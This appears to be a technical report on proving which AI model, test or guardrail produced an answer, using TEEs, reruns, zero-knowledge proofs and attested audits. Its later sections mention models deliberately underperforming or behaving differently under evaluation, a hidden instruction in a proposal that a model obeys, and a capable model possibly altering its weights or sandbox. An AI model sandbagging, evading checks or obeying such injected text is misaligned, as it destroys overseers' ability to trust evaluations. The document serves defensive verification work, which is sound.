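Checking that a cloud company has certified the processor protects against a key stolen elsewhere, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to one processor. An attacker who extracts a key from a server at home can forge any measurement, but the evidence still identifies that server's processor, which no cloud company has certified. The extra check took 5.2 milliseconds for TDX, about 36% as long as the ordinary check of a report. The organisation that certified the processor can also revoke its own certificate at once, without waiting for the chip maker.

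*Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes Data Center Execution Assurance, one of several other schemes with a similar purpose. It matches the ordinary attestation report with a statement from a TPM on the host that the cloud company has vouched for with a signature. If an attacker breaks the link to the TPM, the verifier has only ordinary attestation to rely on.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit |
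|---|---|---|
| AMD's keys for cloud companies | AMD and the cloud company | Works only on SEV-SNP and is meant for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Works only on SGX and TDX |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Depends on that organisation's physical security |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a TPM | Is slower and adds the TPM's own vulnerabilities |
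| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Registering a machine may require a visit or a tamper-evident beacon |

For the applicant, the second column matters more than the technology. Sakurai counts it as an advantage that any organisation, such as a financial institution, can certify its own machines. That suits an institution whose customers already trust it, but if the agency certified its own server, the certificate would prove that the party under suspicion had physical control of the machine. The applicant should accept only a certificate from an organisation independent of the agency. The Alliance's shared registry, which Sakurai considers expensive, fits this case better than he acknowledges, because its members do not have to trust each other.

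Location evidence has no effect on Fabricked or Mior if the cloud company is the attacker. Sakurai also leaves out insiders at the certified data centre and hardware that someone tampered with before delivery. An attacker could extract the key and then sell the machine to the cloud company. Sakurai suggests that the organisation reset the processor's platform information when it installs the machine.

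### Signatures from several vendors

The agency could also score each proposal on two machines, one with an Intel processor and one with an AMD processor, and require both to sign the same answer. A forger would have to defeat both machines. If these two events are independent and have probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability of defeating both is *pq*.

Attestations from two brands of processor are not independent if both machines are in the same room. DDRop, TEE.fail and Battering RAM all affect both vendors because both encrypt memory deterministically and without freshness protection. An official who can open one server can open the other, and the equipment for a second attack costs little. Using two cloud companies in different places would provide much more independence than using two brands of processor.

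Each signature must cover the answer without relying on another vendor's signature. The evidence in the dstack demonstration came from two vendors, but NVIDIA's report was linked to the work only through Intel's, so an attacker only had to break Intel's. Running the model twice doubles the computation, and small numerical differences between machines can produce different answers. Repeating the calculation later avoids the need for a trusted chip.

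### Old records after a break

An agency that keeps answer records for ten years should expect someone to break its platform during that time. Unmitigated Risk lists new attacks or flaws affecting SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP every year from 2023 to 2025. After a break, a reviewer can no longer tell an honest record from a forged one by the attestation report alone, although the break does not make the old records false.

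Someone who steals an attestation key in 2030 can forge a report that appears to come from 2026, but they cannot get a 2026 log entry for it unless they also control the log and its witnesses. The log entry must cover the attestation report as well as the score, or the thief could attach a forged report to an old record.

Reviewers can therefore sort records by the date of the log entry and the firmware version in the report. For Fabricked on an EPYC 7003 server, the result would be roughly this:

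| Log entry | Firmware | What a forger would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | Old | To find the flaw before the researchers reported it to AMD |
| August 2025 to April 2026 | Old | To find the flaw independently or learn of it before publication |
| After April 2026 | Old | Control of the host and the researchers' published method |
| From mid-December 2025 | Updated | A different attack, possibly Mior |

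These dates indicate how likely a forgery is, but they do not rule one out, because an attacker may have known about a flaw for years without telling anyone. They are still useful for deciding which records to re-examine first.

No firmware version fixes WireTap, TEE.fail or DDRop, and the weakness was in the hardware from the day the vendor sold it, so reviewers have to ask who could have reached the machine before the date of the log entry. To help them answer, the agency should store the location certificate and that day's revocation list with each attestation report, and log their digests.

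These dates matter when a server is retired. While the server is in a certified data centre, its reports are good evidence against the agency. Once the cloud company sells it, the buyer can extract the processor's key and sign false reports with it. The company should revoke the certificate before the machine leaves the building. A reviewer should then accept reports logged before the revocation, which are still good evidence, and reject later ones, which could be forged.

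Even if someone breaks the hardware's security, the log still proves that the record existed by a certain time and has not changed since, so the agency cannot replace the 62. But anyone checking the record then has to trust the agency about which program, weights and input produced it.

It may also become uncertain whether the agency issued the record at all. If the record carries only a signature from the key in the TEE, the agency could disown an embarrassing score of 72 by claiming that someone forged it with a stolen attestation key. The agency should therefore also sign every record with its own long-term key before logging it. The applicant should check for that signature when she receives her score, because the agency has little reason to add it once a dispute has begun.

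## Checking an answer by recomputation or mathematical proof

If the agency's weights are in escrow, an expert can run the logged proposal through the model again and see whether it scores 62. This check doesn't rely on an attestation report, so it still works if someone has compromised the attestation hardware. But an unaltered model can give 62 on one run and 64 on the next, so the expert has to know how much difference to accept.

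### Detecting a cheaper model from outside

The agency may itself have been cheated. Many organisations use a model through an API, which accepts a request and usually returns only text. The company that runs the API can save money by sending some requests to a smaller model, an older release or a quantized copy while charging for the advertised model.

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They then tested eight models at each of three services with LLMmap, a tool that sends chosen questions and compares the replies with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the replies resembled those of a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API,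 but only about 37% through the resellers.

A good benchmark score does not rule out a swap. One reseller's "GPT-4o mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The two models score almost the same on a hard science test (44.6% and 42.9%) and differ clearly only on competition mathematics (14.4% and 3.3%). LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps when Zhang and colleagues tested it on models they had set up themselves.

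Quantized copies are harder to catch. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit copies, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. They also tried a statistical test that compares two sets of answers. When only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized copy, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one. A provider can also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

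Honest providers complicate matters because they choose different temperatures, word-repetition penalties and hidden prompts, all of which change the text. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for this in three steps:

1. The auditor runs the claimed model over each answer and measures how surprising its tokens (words or parts of words) are. If *s* is a token's surprise, *H* the surprise the model expects at that point and σ² its variance, the answer's score is z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ².
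2. The auditor picks the temperature that brings the sum of all the *z* scores closest to zero. This absorbs settings that shift every answer in the same direction.
3. The auditor counts the answers with *z* above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than honest settings would produce.

On 26 honest API endpoints, at most 6.9% of simulated audits raised a false alarm. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, an audit of 200 requests detected it with at least 69% probability in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier tests, including the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected nothing at that substitution rate under the same calibration. An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor.

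The method fails when the substitute is very similar to the claimed model. In one setting, the audit missed the previous release of the same model at least 93% of the time, even when that release wrote a quarter of the answers. The audit also almost never flagged the three Qwen endpoints that used 4-bit weights. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders cannot test closed models this way. All these tests judge a service as a whole, so the agency could use them to decide whether to change supplier, but the applicant could not use them to find out which model wrote her 62.

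### Why the same input can give different answers

To check a particular answer, someone has to repeat the calculation. At each step, a language model gives every possible token a number called a logit, and a sampler picks one token, partly at random. A rerun with a different random seed will therefore usually produce different text.

At temperature 0, the sampler always takes the token with the highest logit, so the output should not vary by chance. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that API answers still vary at this setting. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, the outputs never matched exactly.

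The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because each addition rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in pieces, and how they divide a list slightly changes the result. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, servers process requests from several users in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software divides the sums. The same proposal can therefore get different logits depending on how busy the server is.

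These differences are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model selects, and the rest of the output depends on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the problem is especially pronounced in models that reason at length before answering.

Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers with standard software, but only one with its batch-invariant version. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, says that version lowers throughput by about 20%, but adds that DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 models. Gond, Kamath and colleagues, in *LLM-42*, object that such software slows every request, including those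 nobody needs to reproduce. Turning batching off also works, but it slows a server severely, which a funding agency with several weeks to process a few thousand proposals could accept.

Cankaya shows that ordinary software can also give exactly repeatable results if the provider records five things:

- the type of graphics processor
- the exact weights, in the form the server used
- how the provider split the model across processors
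- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

The one exception was a routine for some integer-quantized models that adds results in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates NVIDIA graphics processors on an ordinary processor. For one type of block in the model Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. An auditor ten years from now would therefore not need a working H100. The program does not yet cover the mixture-of-experts design, which most leading models use.

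In Cankaya's tests, the number of other requests in the batch mattered but their content did not. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports an exception in software that turns text into embeddings, lists of numbers representing its meaning. When the software used 8-bit arithmetic scaled to the whole batch, the numbers in an embedding changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other texts, compared with about 0.0000001 for 32-bit arithmetic. An agency using such 8-bit arithmetic would have to keep the whole batch, including other applicants' proposals, to repeat one score.

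### Comparing calculations within a tolerance

When a verifier cannot repeat a calculation exactly, it can compare its own calculation with the provider's and allow for rounding differences. *TOPLOC* (2025) does this with activations, the intermediate values inside a model. The provider saves a fingerprint of the largest activations in the final layer, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier then runs the model over the finished answer and compares its activations with the fingerprint. This is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but must write new text one token at a time. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on strangers' computers, used TOPLOC to check the output of those computers up to 100 times faster than they had produced it.

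TOPLOC's developers reported that it detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found that its single threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantization. Their own Activation-DiFR multiplies the activations *a* by a random matrix *P* that both sides know, which shortens the list but roughly preserves distances. The verifier then measures

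d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

where *â* stands for the verifier's own activations. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly.

Activation fingerprints show that the right model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it, which is a serious weakness when a grant decision is contested. An official could change a score in the model's assessment from 72 to 62, run the genuine model over the altered text and save a valid fingerprint.

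Token-DiFR closes this gap by repeating the sampler's choice. Many servers add random noise *g*, generated from a seed, to the logits ℓ and pick the token with the highest total ℓ + T·g, where *T* is the temperature. A verifier with the same seed can compute the same noise. If the verifier would have picked token *v* and the provider reported token *c*, the score for that position is

δ = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c)

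δ is zero when the tokens agree and small when rounding changed which of two nearly tied tokens was chosen. A different model or an edited answer tends to produce larger values. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the range that honest machines produce.

Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but it needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change that reduces the server's working memory use. Detection was harder when the provider and verifier used different equipment. For one model, the outputs of two honest software packages differed about as much as those of an honest server and a server that used the memory-saving change.

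A score of 62 is only a token or two, so the agency should also record the written justification and rerun that. An average over 500 tokens can hide one altered token, so in a dispute the expert should also check δ for the digits of the score. If the model gave 72 a much higher probability than 62, δ for those digits will be large.

### Where to set the threshold

If a service does not reveal its seeds, the verifier can compare only the final text. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tested how well this works on a Claude model's answers to general-knowledge questions. The verifier reran each question up to five times and used embeddings to measure how far the recorded answer was in meaning from each new one. It accepted the recorded answer if the median distance was below a fixed threshold.

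On questions that Alimoğlu had not used to set it, the threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs of answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs that answered different questions. But in 27 of 29 trials, it also accepted a dishonest provider's confident wrong answer to the right question. One such answer reversed the order of two Civil War battles, but its embedding differed little from the honest answer's because both texts were about the same battles. More reruns did not help because they only measured the same small distance more precisely.

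Alimoğlu then derived a separate threshold for each question from how much the reruns differed among themselves:

median distance to the reruns ≤ μ + σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between pairs of reruns. The rule caught 19 of the 29 false answers and accepted all 15 honest ones. The best fixed threshold that also accepted all the honest answers caught only nine. But with three reruns instead of five, the rule rejected three of the 15 honest answers, because three distances are too few to estimate the spread.

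The same rule works on numbers. Suppose five reruns of the applicant's proposal give 70, 72, 71, 73 and 72. The ten distances between them have a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the threshold is 2.2. A recorded score of 62 has a median distance of 10 and fails clearly. A recorded score of 70 has a median distance of 2 and passes. The check would therefore miss an official changing a 72 to a 70, which matters if the cut-off for funding is 71. To detect changes that small, the agency needs a recorded seed and an exact rerun.

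### How many answers to rerun

A busy service cannot rerun everything, but random checks can catch a provider that cheats often. Suppose a service gives 30,000 answers a year, of which 300 are false, and an auditor reruns each answer with a probability of 1%. If the comparison is perfect, each false answer escapes with a probability of 0.99, and all of them escape with a probability of

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

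So the auditor has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the comparison recognises a false answer only with probability *d*, the chance that all 300 escape becomes (1 − 0.01d)³⁰⁰. Alimoğlu's detection rates, which come from one small experiment, show how much this matters:

| Comparison | False answers it recognises | Chance that all 300 escape |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 5% |
| Threshold set for each question | 66% | 14% |
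| Fixed threshold | 7% | 81% |

False alarms are the other problem. Suppose the comparison also flags 1% of honest answers. Of the 300 answers the auditor reruns, about 297 are honest and three are false, so the auditor can expect about three false alarms and at most three real ones. Even if the service never cheats, the chance of at least one alarm in 300 reruns is 95%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, that chance falls to 3%. An auditor with a less precise test should examine each flagged answer more closely, ideally with an exact rerun, before accusing anyone.

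The number of reruns needed to catch a false answer depends on the share of answers that are false and hardly at all on the size of the service. Cankaya calculates that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Random checks do little to protect the applicant, though. If an official lowered only her score, a 1% sample would miss it 99% of the time. The agency should therefore rerun every contested answer. With a few thousand proposals, it could afford to have an outsider rerun every answer, contested or not.

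### Why the log has to come first

A rerun is convincing only if the agency can no longer choose which model, input and settings to use. Otherwise it could wait for the complaint and then look for a rubric, seed or batch size that happens to give 62. The agency can rule this out by logging digests of the model, the full input and the settings when it issues the score. The auditor should choose which answers to check only after the agency has logged them. INTELLECT-2 relied on participants not knowing which batches the project would check, which gave them a reason to compute all of them honestly.

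The agency could search for a convenient seed before it logs anything. If 5% of seeds give the proposal 62 or less, an official who tries 60 seeds has a 95% chance of finding one, and the result will pass every rerun. The agency should compute the seed from values it does not control, such as the proposal's digest and a random number that someone else publishes after the submission deadline.

The log should also include the rule for comparing answers. Alimoğlu's system records a digest of the distance measure and threshold with each answer, but Alimoğlu concedes that a provider could choose both after seeing the output. An agency can avoid this by logging the rule before the funding round. The agency also needs to keep the input, output and rule. In Alimoğlu's system, an answer fails if the provider cannot produce all three within a set period, although nobody can tell a deliberate refusal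 from a network fault.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Rerunning an answer requires somebody to see the weights, the rubric and the proposal. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The agency publishes a commitment *C* to its weights *W*, made with a random value *r*, and then proves this statement about an input *x* and an answer *y*:

There are values W and r such that C = Commit(W, r) and y = Model(W, x)

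The verifier learns that the statement is true but nothing else about *W*. The agency can hide the rubric and the proposal behind commitments in the same way, so even an auditor who isn't allowed to read unpublished research could check the score. The proof has to include the sampler and its seed; otherwise the agency could still choose among several answers.

It may seem odd that checking can take less work than calculating. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that A × B = D. The verifier picks a random list of numbers *v* and checks whether

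A(Bv) = Dv

Multiplying two tables with *n* rows and columns the usual way takes about n³ steps, but this check takes about 3n². If the random numbers come from a large enough range, a wrong *D* almost never passes. zkLLM, a 2024 proof system, uses a more elaborate method that also tests equations at random points, and it keeps the weights hidden.

The prover does most of the computation. According to Karvonen and colleagues, zkLLM takes 986 seconds to prepare the commitment for a model with 13 billion parameters, then 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. ZKTorch, a 2025 system, took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At zkLLM's speed, proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take about 18 days. That estimate may be too high, because one pass over a finished answer covers all its tokens, so a single larger proof could in principle replace thousands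 of small ones. Cankaya wrote in June 2026 that proofs for language models had become significantly faster, but two months later Allen and colleagues still considered them impractical for large models.

Proofs also need exact arithmetic. The agency would have to convert its model to whole numbers and score with the converted version, or the proof would describe a slightly different calculation. A buyer should also ask what a product hides. Allen and colleagues point out that people often call proofs "zero-knowledge" when they are merely short and quick to check, and such a proof might reveal something about the weights.

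### Choosing a method

Cai and colleagues measured how much a TEE slows a model with 8 billion parameters on one H100. Throughput fell by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request. The table compares this with the other two methods.

| | TEE | Recomputation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 3% to 15% of throughput in that test | One more run for each answer checked | Many times the cost of the answer |
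| Delay | Evidence comes with the answer | Evidence comes after the rerun | Evidence comes minutes to days later |
| Who sees the weights and proposal | Nobody outside the TEE, if the hardware holds | Whoever reruns the answer | Nobody but the prover |
| Whom one must trust | The chip maker and anyone who can reach the machine | Whoever reruns the answer | The designers of the proof system and its software |

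In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems in use, and found none adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. A funding agency is a much weaker opponent, and combining methods can make up for the weaknesses of each. The agency could score proposals in a TEE, log the seed and settings, and let a university rerun disputed answers on its own hardware. If the weights must stay secret, the university could do this in a TEE that it controls. The agency's staff could not reach that machine, and the agency would know from the attestation report that the university could not copy the weights without breaking the hardware.

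## Proving that a safety test or guardrail ran

Rerunning the applicant's proposal can show whether the announced model produced her score, but not whether anyone tested that model for bias or whether a filter removed hidden instructions from her competitors' proposals before the model read them. Suppose the agency claims to have done both. Tests and filters are programs, so a TEE can attest that they ran, just as it can for a model.

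### A secret test of a secret model

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The auditor wants to keep the questions secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model on them, while the developer wants to keep the weights secret. Imamura's attested evaluation hides only the weights, since the test program is public. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that hides both and lets users check later that the model they are using is the one that was tested.

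Their method has three steps:

1. **Prepare.** This step is optional. The developer sends encrypted weights to a TEE, which quantizes them and signs a statement linking the digests of the full and quantized versions.
2. **Audit.** A new TEE starts from a public image and creates a key pair. The developer and the auditor each check its attestation report. The developer then encrypts the weights for that TEE, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area that protects the rest of the program. It publishes one combined result, *R*, along with an attestation containing the digests of the model and the test, and shuts down.
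3. **Use.** The TEE that will serve users downloads the earlier attestations from a transparency log and includes them in its own report. It then receives the weights, and stops if their digest is not the expected one. With every answer, it returns an attestation covering

Hash(M) ‖ p ‖ x ‖ R

Here *M* is the model, *p* the prompt and *x* the answer. In the funding case, the applicant could confirm that the model that gave her 62 got a particular result on the bias test, even though she could not read the test questions.

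Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals:

| Goal | Meaning | How the system meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The evidence identifies the weights and code | The TEE hashes them |
| Audit verifiability | The result belongs to an approved version of the test | The TEE hashes the test code and questions |
| Confidentiality | The weights and questions stay secret | Each side encrypts its secret for a key that exists only in the TEE |
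| Transparency | Outsiders can see which programs ran | The image, build scripts and digests are public |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one user's session reaches another | Each session starts in a fresh virtual machine with empty memory |
| Output verifiability | A user can tie an answer to the audited model | The TEE attests to every answer |

The published pseudocode for the audit step needs a correction. It passes the digests of the model and the test to the attestation function but publishes the result, *R*, separately. If someone implemented it literally, the operator could attach a better result to a genuine attestation. The signed data must also include *R*.

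The system also depends on the maker of the TEE. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running every step on several makers' TEEs, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. That makes a false result harder to pass off, but it also makes the weights and the questions more likely to leak, because a flaw in any one of the TEEs would expose them. Schnabl and colleagues also assume that memory encryption will stop physical attackers, but TEE.fail and DDRop have since undermined that assumption for Intel and AMD hardware.

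### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rounded to 4 bits, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, XSum asks for short summaries, and ToxicChat contains real users' messages, some of them attempts to make a chatbot produce harmful text. The GPU in the last column ran the model at 16-bit precision.

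| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' figures, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. They report a ratio of 21.7, but their figures give that ratio for the ordinary four-core machine. Most of the extra cost comes from running a language model without a GPU, and the TEE itself accounts for a factor of 2.2. They expected a GPU that supports confidential computing to bring the overhead down to about five times. Cai and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 15% on an H100, which suggests the overhead could be much lower.

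The Prepare step lets a developer audit the quantized model and serve the full one, but the quantized model is a rough substitute. Accuracy on MMLU differed by more than seven percentage points between the 4-bit model in the TEE and the 16-bit model on the GPU. Their toxicity rates were closer, at 12 and 13 toxic replies out of 500, but these counts are too small to rule out a real difference. A developer with access to confidential GPUs should audit the version that users will get.

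### Pilots with real secrets

The UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried a similar evaluation in 2024 with OpenMined, which develops privacy software. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. It tested the software but did not protect valuable secrets on both sides.

Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model on 27 August 2026. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps secret, with prompts from the AILuminate benchmark that no model had processed before. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Singapore's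 AI Safety Institute then ran its own secret prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Both tests ran on Google's cloud, with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100.

The code that runs a model can contain trade secrets too. But if AVERI can't read Google's code, it can't check whether that code copies the prompts and sends them out. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the TEE.

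The pilot could not follow this rule completely. Gemini relied on proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could neither inspect all the code nor confine it to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders could not reproduce individual builds of the operating system, because each build takes a private signing key as an input. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, although the general design calls for every participant to verify it independently.

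Google therefore built the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the evidence. The pilot shows that a company and an outside evaluator can carry out such a test on a commercial model. It is weaker evidence that Google could not have read the prompts.

Trask and colleagues do not report the model's scores, and their figure of less than 5% overhead comes from earlier NVIDIA work. They found that legal agreements and code review delayed such projects more than computing did. They do not describe an equivalent of the third step in Attestable Audits, so a Gemini user cannot check that the model answering them is the one AVERI tested.

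### Proving that a filter ran

A guardrail is a program that checks an AI system's inputs, answers or actions and blocks those that break its rules. A developer may advertise one and then turn it off to save money. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, let users check that an open-source guardrail ran, while the developer's agent stays secret:

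1. The developer starts a public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail, in a TEE. The hardware measures it.
2. The developer loads the private agent. The measurement does not cover the agent because it arrives later.
3. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs and outputs, and its tool calls where there are any, through the guardrail.
4. When the response *r* to the input *x* is ready, the wrapper requests an attestation that includes d = Hash(x, r).
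5. The user checks the hardware's signature, compares the measurement with one she has computed from the public code, and recomputes *d* from her own copies of *x* and *r*.

The hardware signs a new report for every response, so the evidence does not depend on a long-lived signing key in the program. Jin and colleagues also allow a version in which *d* covers only the response. Normally *d* should cover the input too, because otherwise a developer could present a response that passed the filter for one question as the answer to another.

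The tests of the method ran on Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as its model. The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which picks out factual claims and checks them through web searches.

| Operation | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Response to a ToxicChat prompt | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
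| Loki check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Response to a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |
| Producing the attestation | – | 98 ms | – |
| Verifying it | – | 5 ms | – |

The times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are approximate. Someone chatting with an agent would hardly notice the extra tenth of a second for attestation. The machine cost 18.5 times as much as the smallest one that could run the agent without a TEE, but that was only $0.192 an hour.

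Jin and colleagues also simulated three kinds of cheating. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time.

Part of the safety check ran outside the TEE, however, because the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard 3 through the API of another company, OpenRouter. The measurement identifies the code that made the request but not the model that answered it, so a stricter version would run the classifier inside the TEE. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust outside APIs.

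### What not to trust

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety, and their measurements support the warning. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and 41% of the content it flagged was safe. Loki caught 81% of the false claims.

Because the guardrail is open source, a dishonest developer can download it and try different wordings until a harmful answer passes. Every answer would still come with a valid proof, because the guardrail did run. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers in this way.

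The private agent is another weak point. If it can execute commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts from the developer, not executable code, and fixing any flaws in the wrapper.

### Program identity and program behaviour

A measurement identifies a program, but the program's behavior also depends on its inputs, data it loads later and mistakes in its code. Attestation can therefore confirm that the agency ran the agreed test and filter even when neither caught the danger.

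Rare failures are easy to miss. If a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 conversations, the chance that it never does so in 500 independent test prompts is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

More prompts help only if they are the right kind. For example, a test for bias between large and small universities could miss a bias against first-time applicants, however many proposals it included. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it was very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested.

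A model can also behave differently during a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations. A model that detects test questions by their style can behave well in the audit and badly in use, and the digests will still match because the weights are the same. Keeping the questions secret prevents the developer from training on them, but the model could still detect that they look like a test.

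Even an honest model may act differently once someone gives it new instructions and tools. Ansari argues that an agent's capability depends as much on the surrounding software as on the model. A bias test of the model alone would therefore be weak evidence about an agent that looks up applicants' publications before scoring them. Testing the whole agent is more relevant but harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation to the results.

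Misleading text in the input can still cause failures when the filter and model are both attested. If an applicant hides an instruction in her proposal, the filter may miss it and the model may obey it, as the agent in CORDE's café demonstration did.

### Memory corruption after launch

In all of these cases, the program still runs as written, but memory corruption changes what it does while it is running. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could guard against this. If a highly capable model tried to alter its weights or sandbox, they suggest, the digest would no longer match and the machine would halt. An ordinary launch measurement can't detect such a change, because the hardware computes it only once, at launch.

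Suppose the scoring program reserves 200 bytes for a proposal's title but does not check the length. A longer title overwrites whatever comes next in memory. If the neighbouring value determines which instruction runs next, whoever wrote the title may be able to take control of the program. If the neighbouring value is the score, the title can change it from 62 to 90. Either way, the launch measurement stays the same, new attestation reports still contain it, and the signing key is still in memory.

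Some earlier defences record the order in which a program runs its instructions. They can miss an attack that changes only data, because a program may follow the same steps whether it prints 62 or 90.

Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, start from the observation that these attacks begin with an unintended write into the program's memory. They therefore measure every input as well as the program, a method they call External-Input Attestation. A more privileged part of the TEE, which the program cannot alter, receives each input first. It copies the input to memory that the host cannot change, hashes it, and adds the result to a chain:

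EIM_i = H(EIM_(i−1) ‖ H(e_i))

Here *e_i* is the *i*-th input and EIM stands for external-input measurement. The program receives each input only after that input has been added to the chain. A malicious input is therefore recorded before it can do any damage, and the program it takes over can't erase the entry. The user computes the same chain from the inputs she meant to send. If both the launch measurement and the chain match, the host has not added, removed, altered or reordered anything.

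The program may still contain the bug, and the user's own data might trigger it. Huang and colleagues treat that as a reliability problem, because no attacker supplied the input.

Their method works only if the verifier knows all the inputs, which is realistic for training on a public dataset or for a session with a single user. But if one scoring program handles thousands of confidential proposals, an applicant cannot compute the chain. An auditor with access to every proposal could, but might still miss the attack, because an overlong title submitted by a competitor is a real input and the chain would match. Starting a fresh program for each proposal would at least keep a malicious file from affecting anyone else's score.

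The overhead was modest for small workloads. Training two small image-recognition networks took 0.44% to 5.89% longer, and running them took 0.53% to 18.3% longer, with the largest increase for the smaller network and small batches. Hashing took 1.51 milliseconds per 4 kilobytes on an AMD processor, so a proposal with 100 kilobytes of text would add about 40 milliseconds. At the same rate, loading 16 gigabytes of weights would take more than an hour and a half. A large model would need faster hashing, which Huang and colleagues leave to future work. They also do not cover physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour.

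### Whether it helps to know which check ran

Despite these objections, Jin and colleagues think an imperfect check is still worth attesting, because outsiders can then look for its faults. They expect few users to judge a guardrail for themselves, and want researchers to use benchmarks and deliberate attacks to establish which open guardrails deserve trust. Users would then demand proof that one of those guardrails ran.

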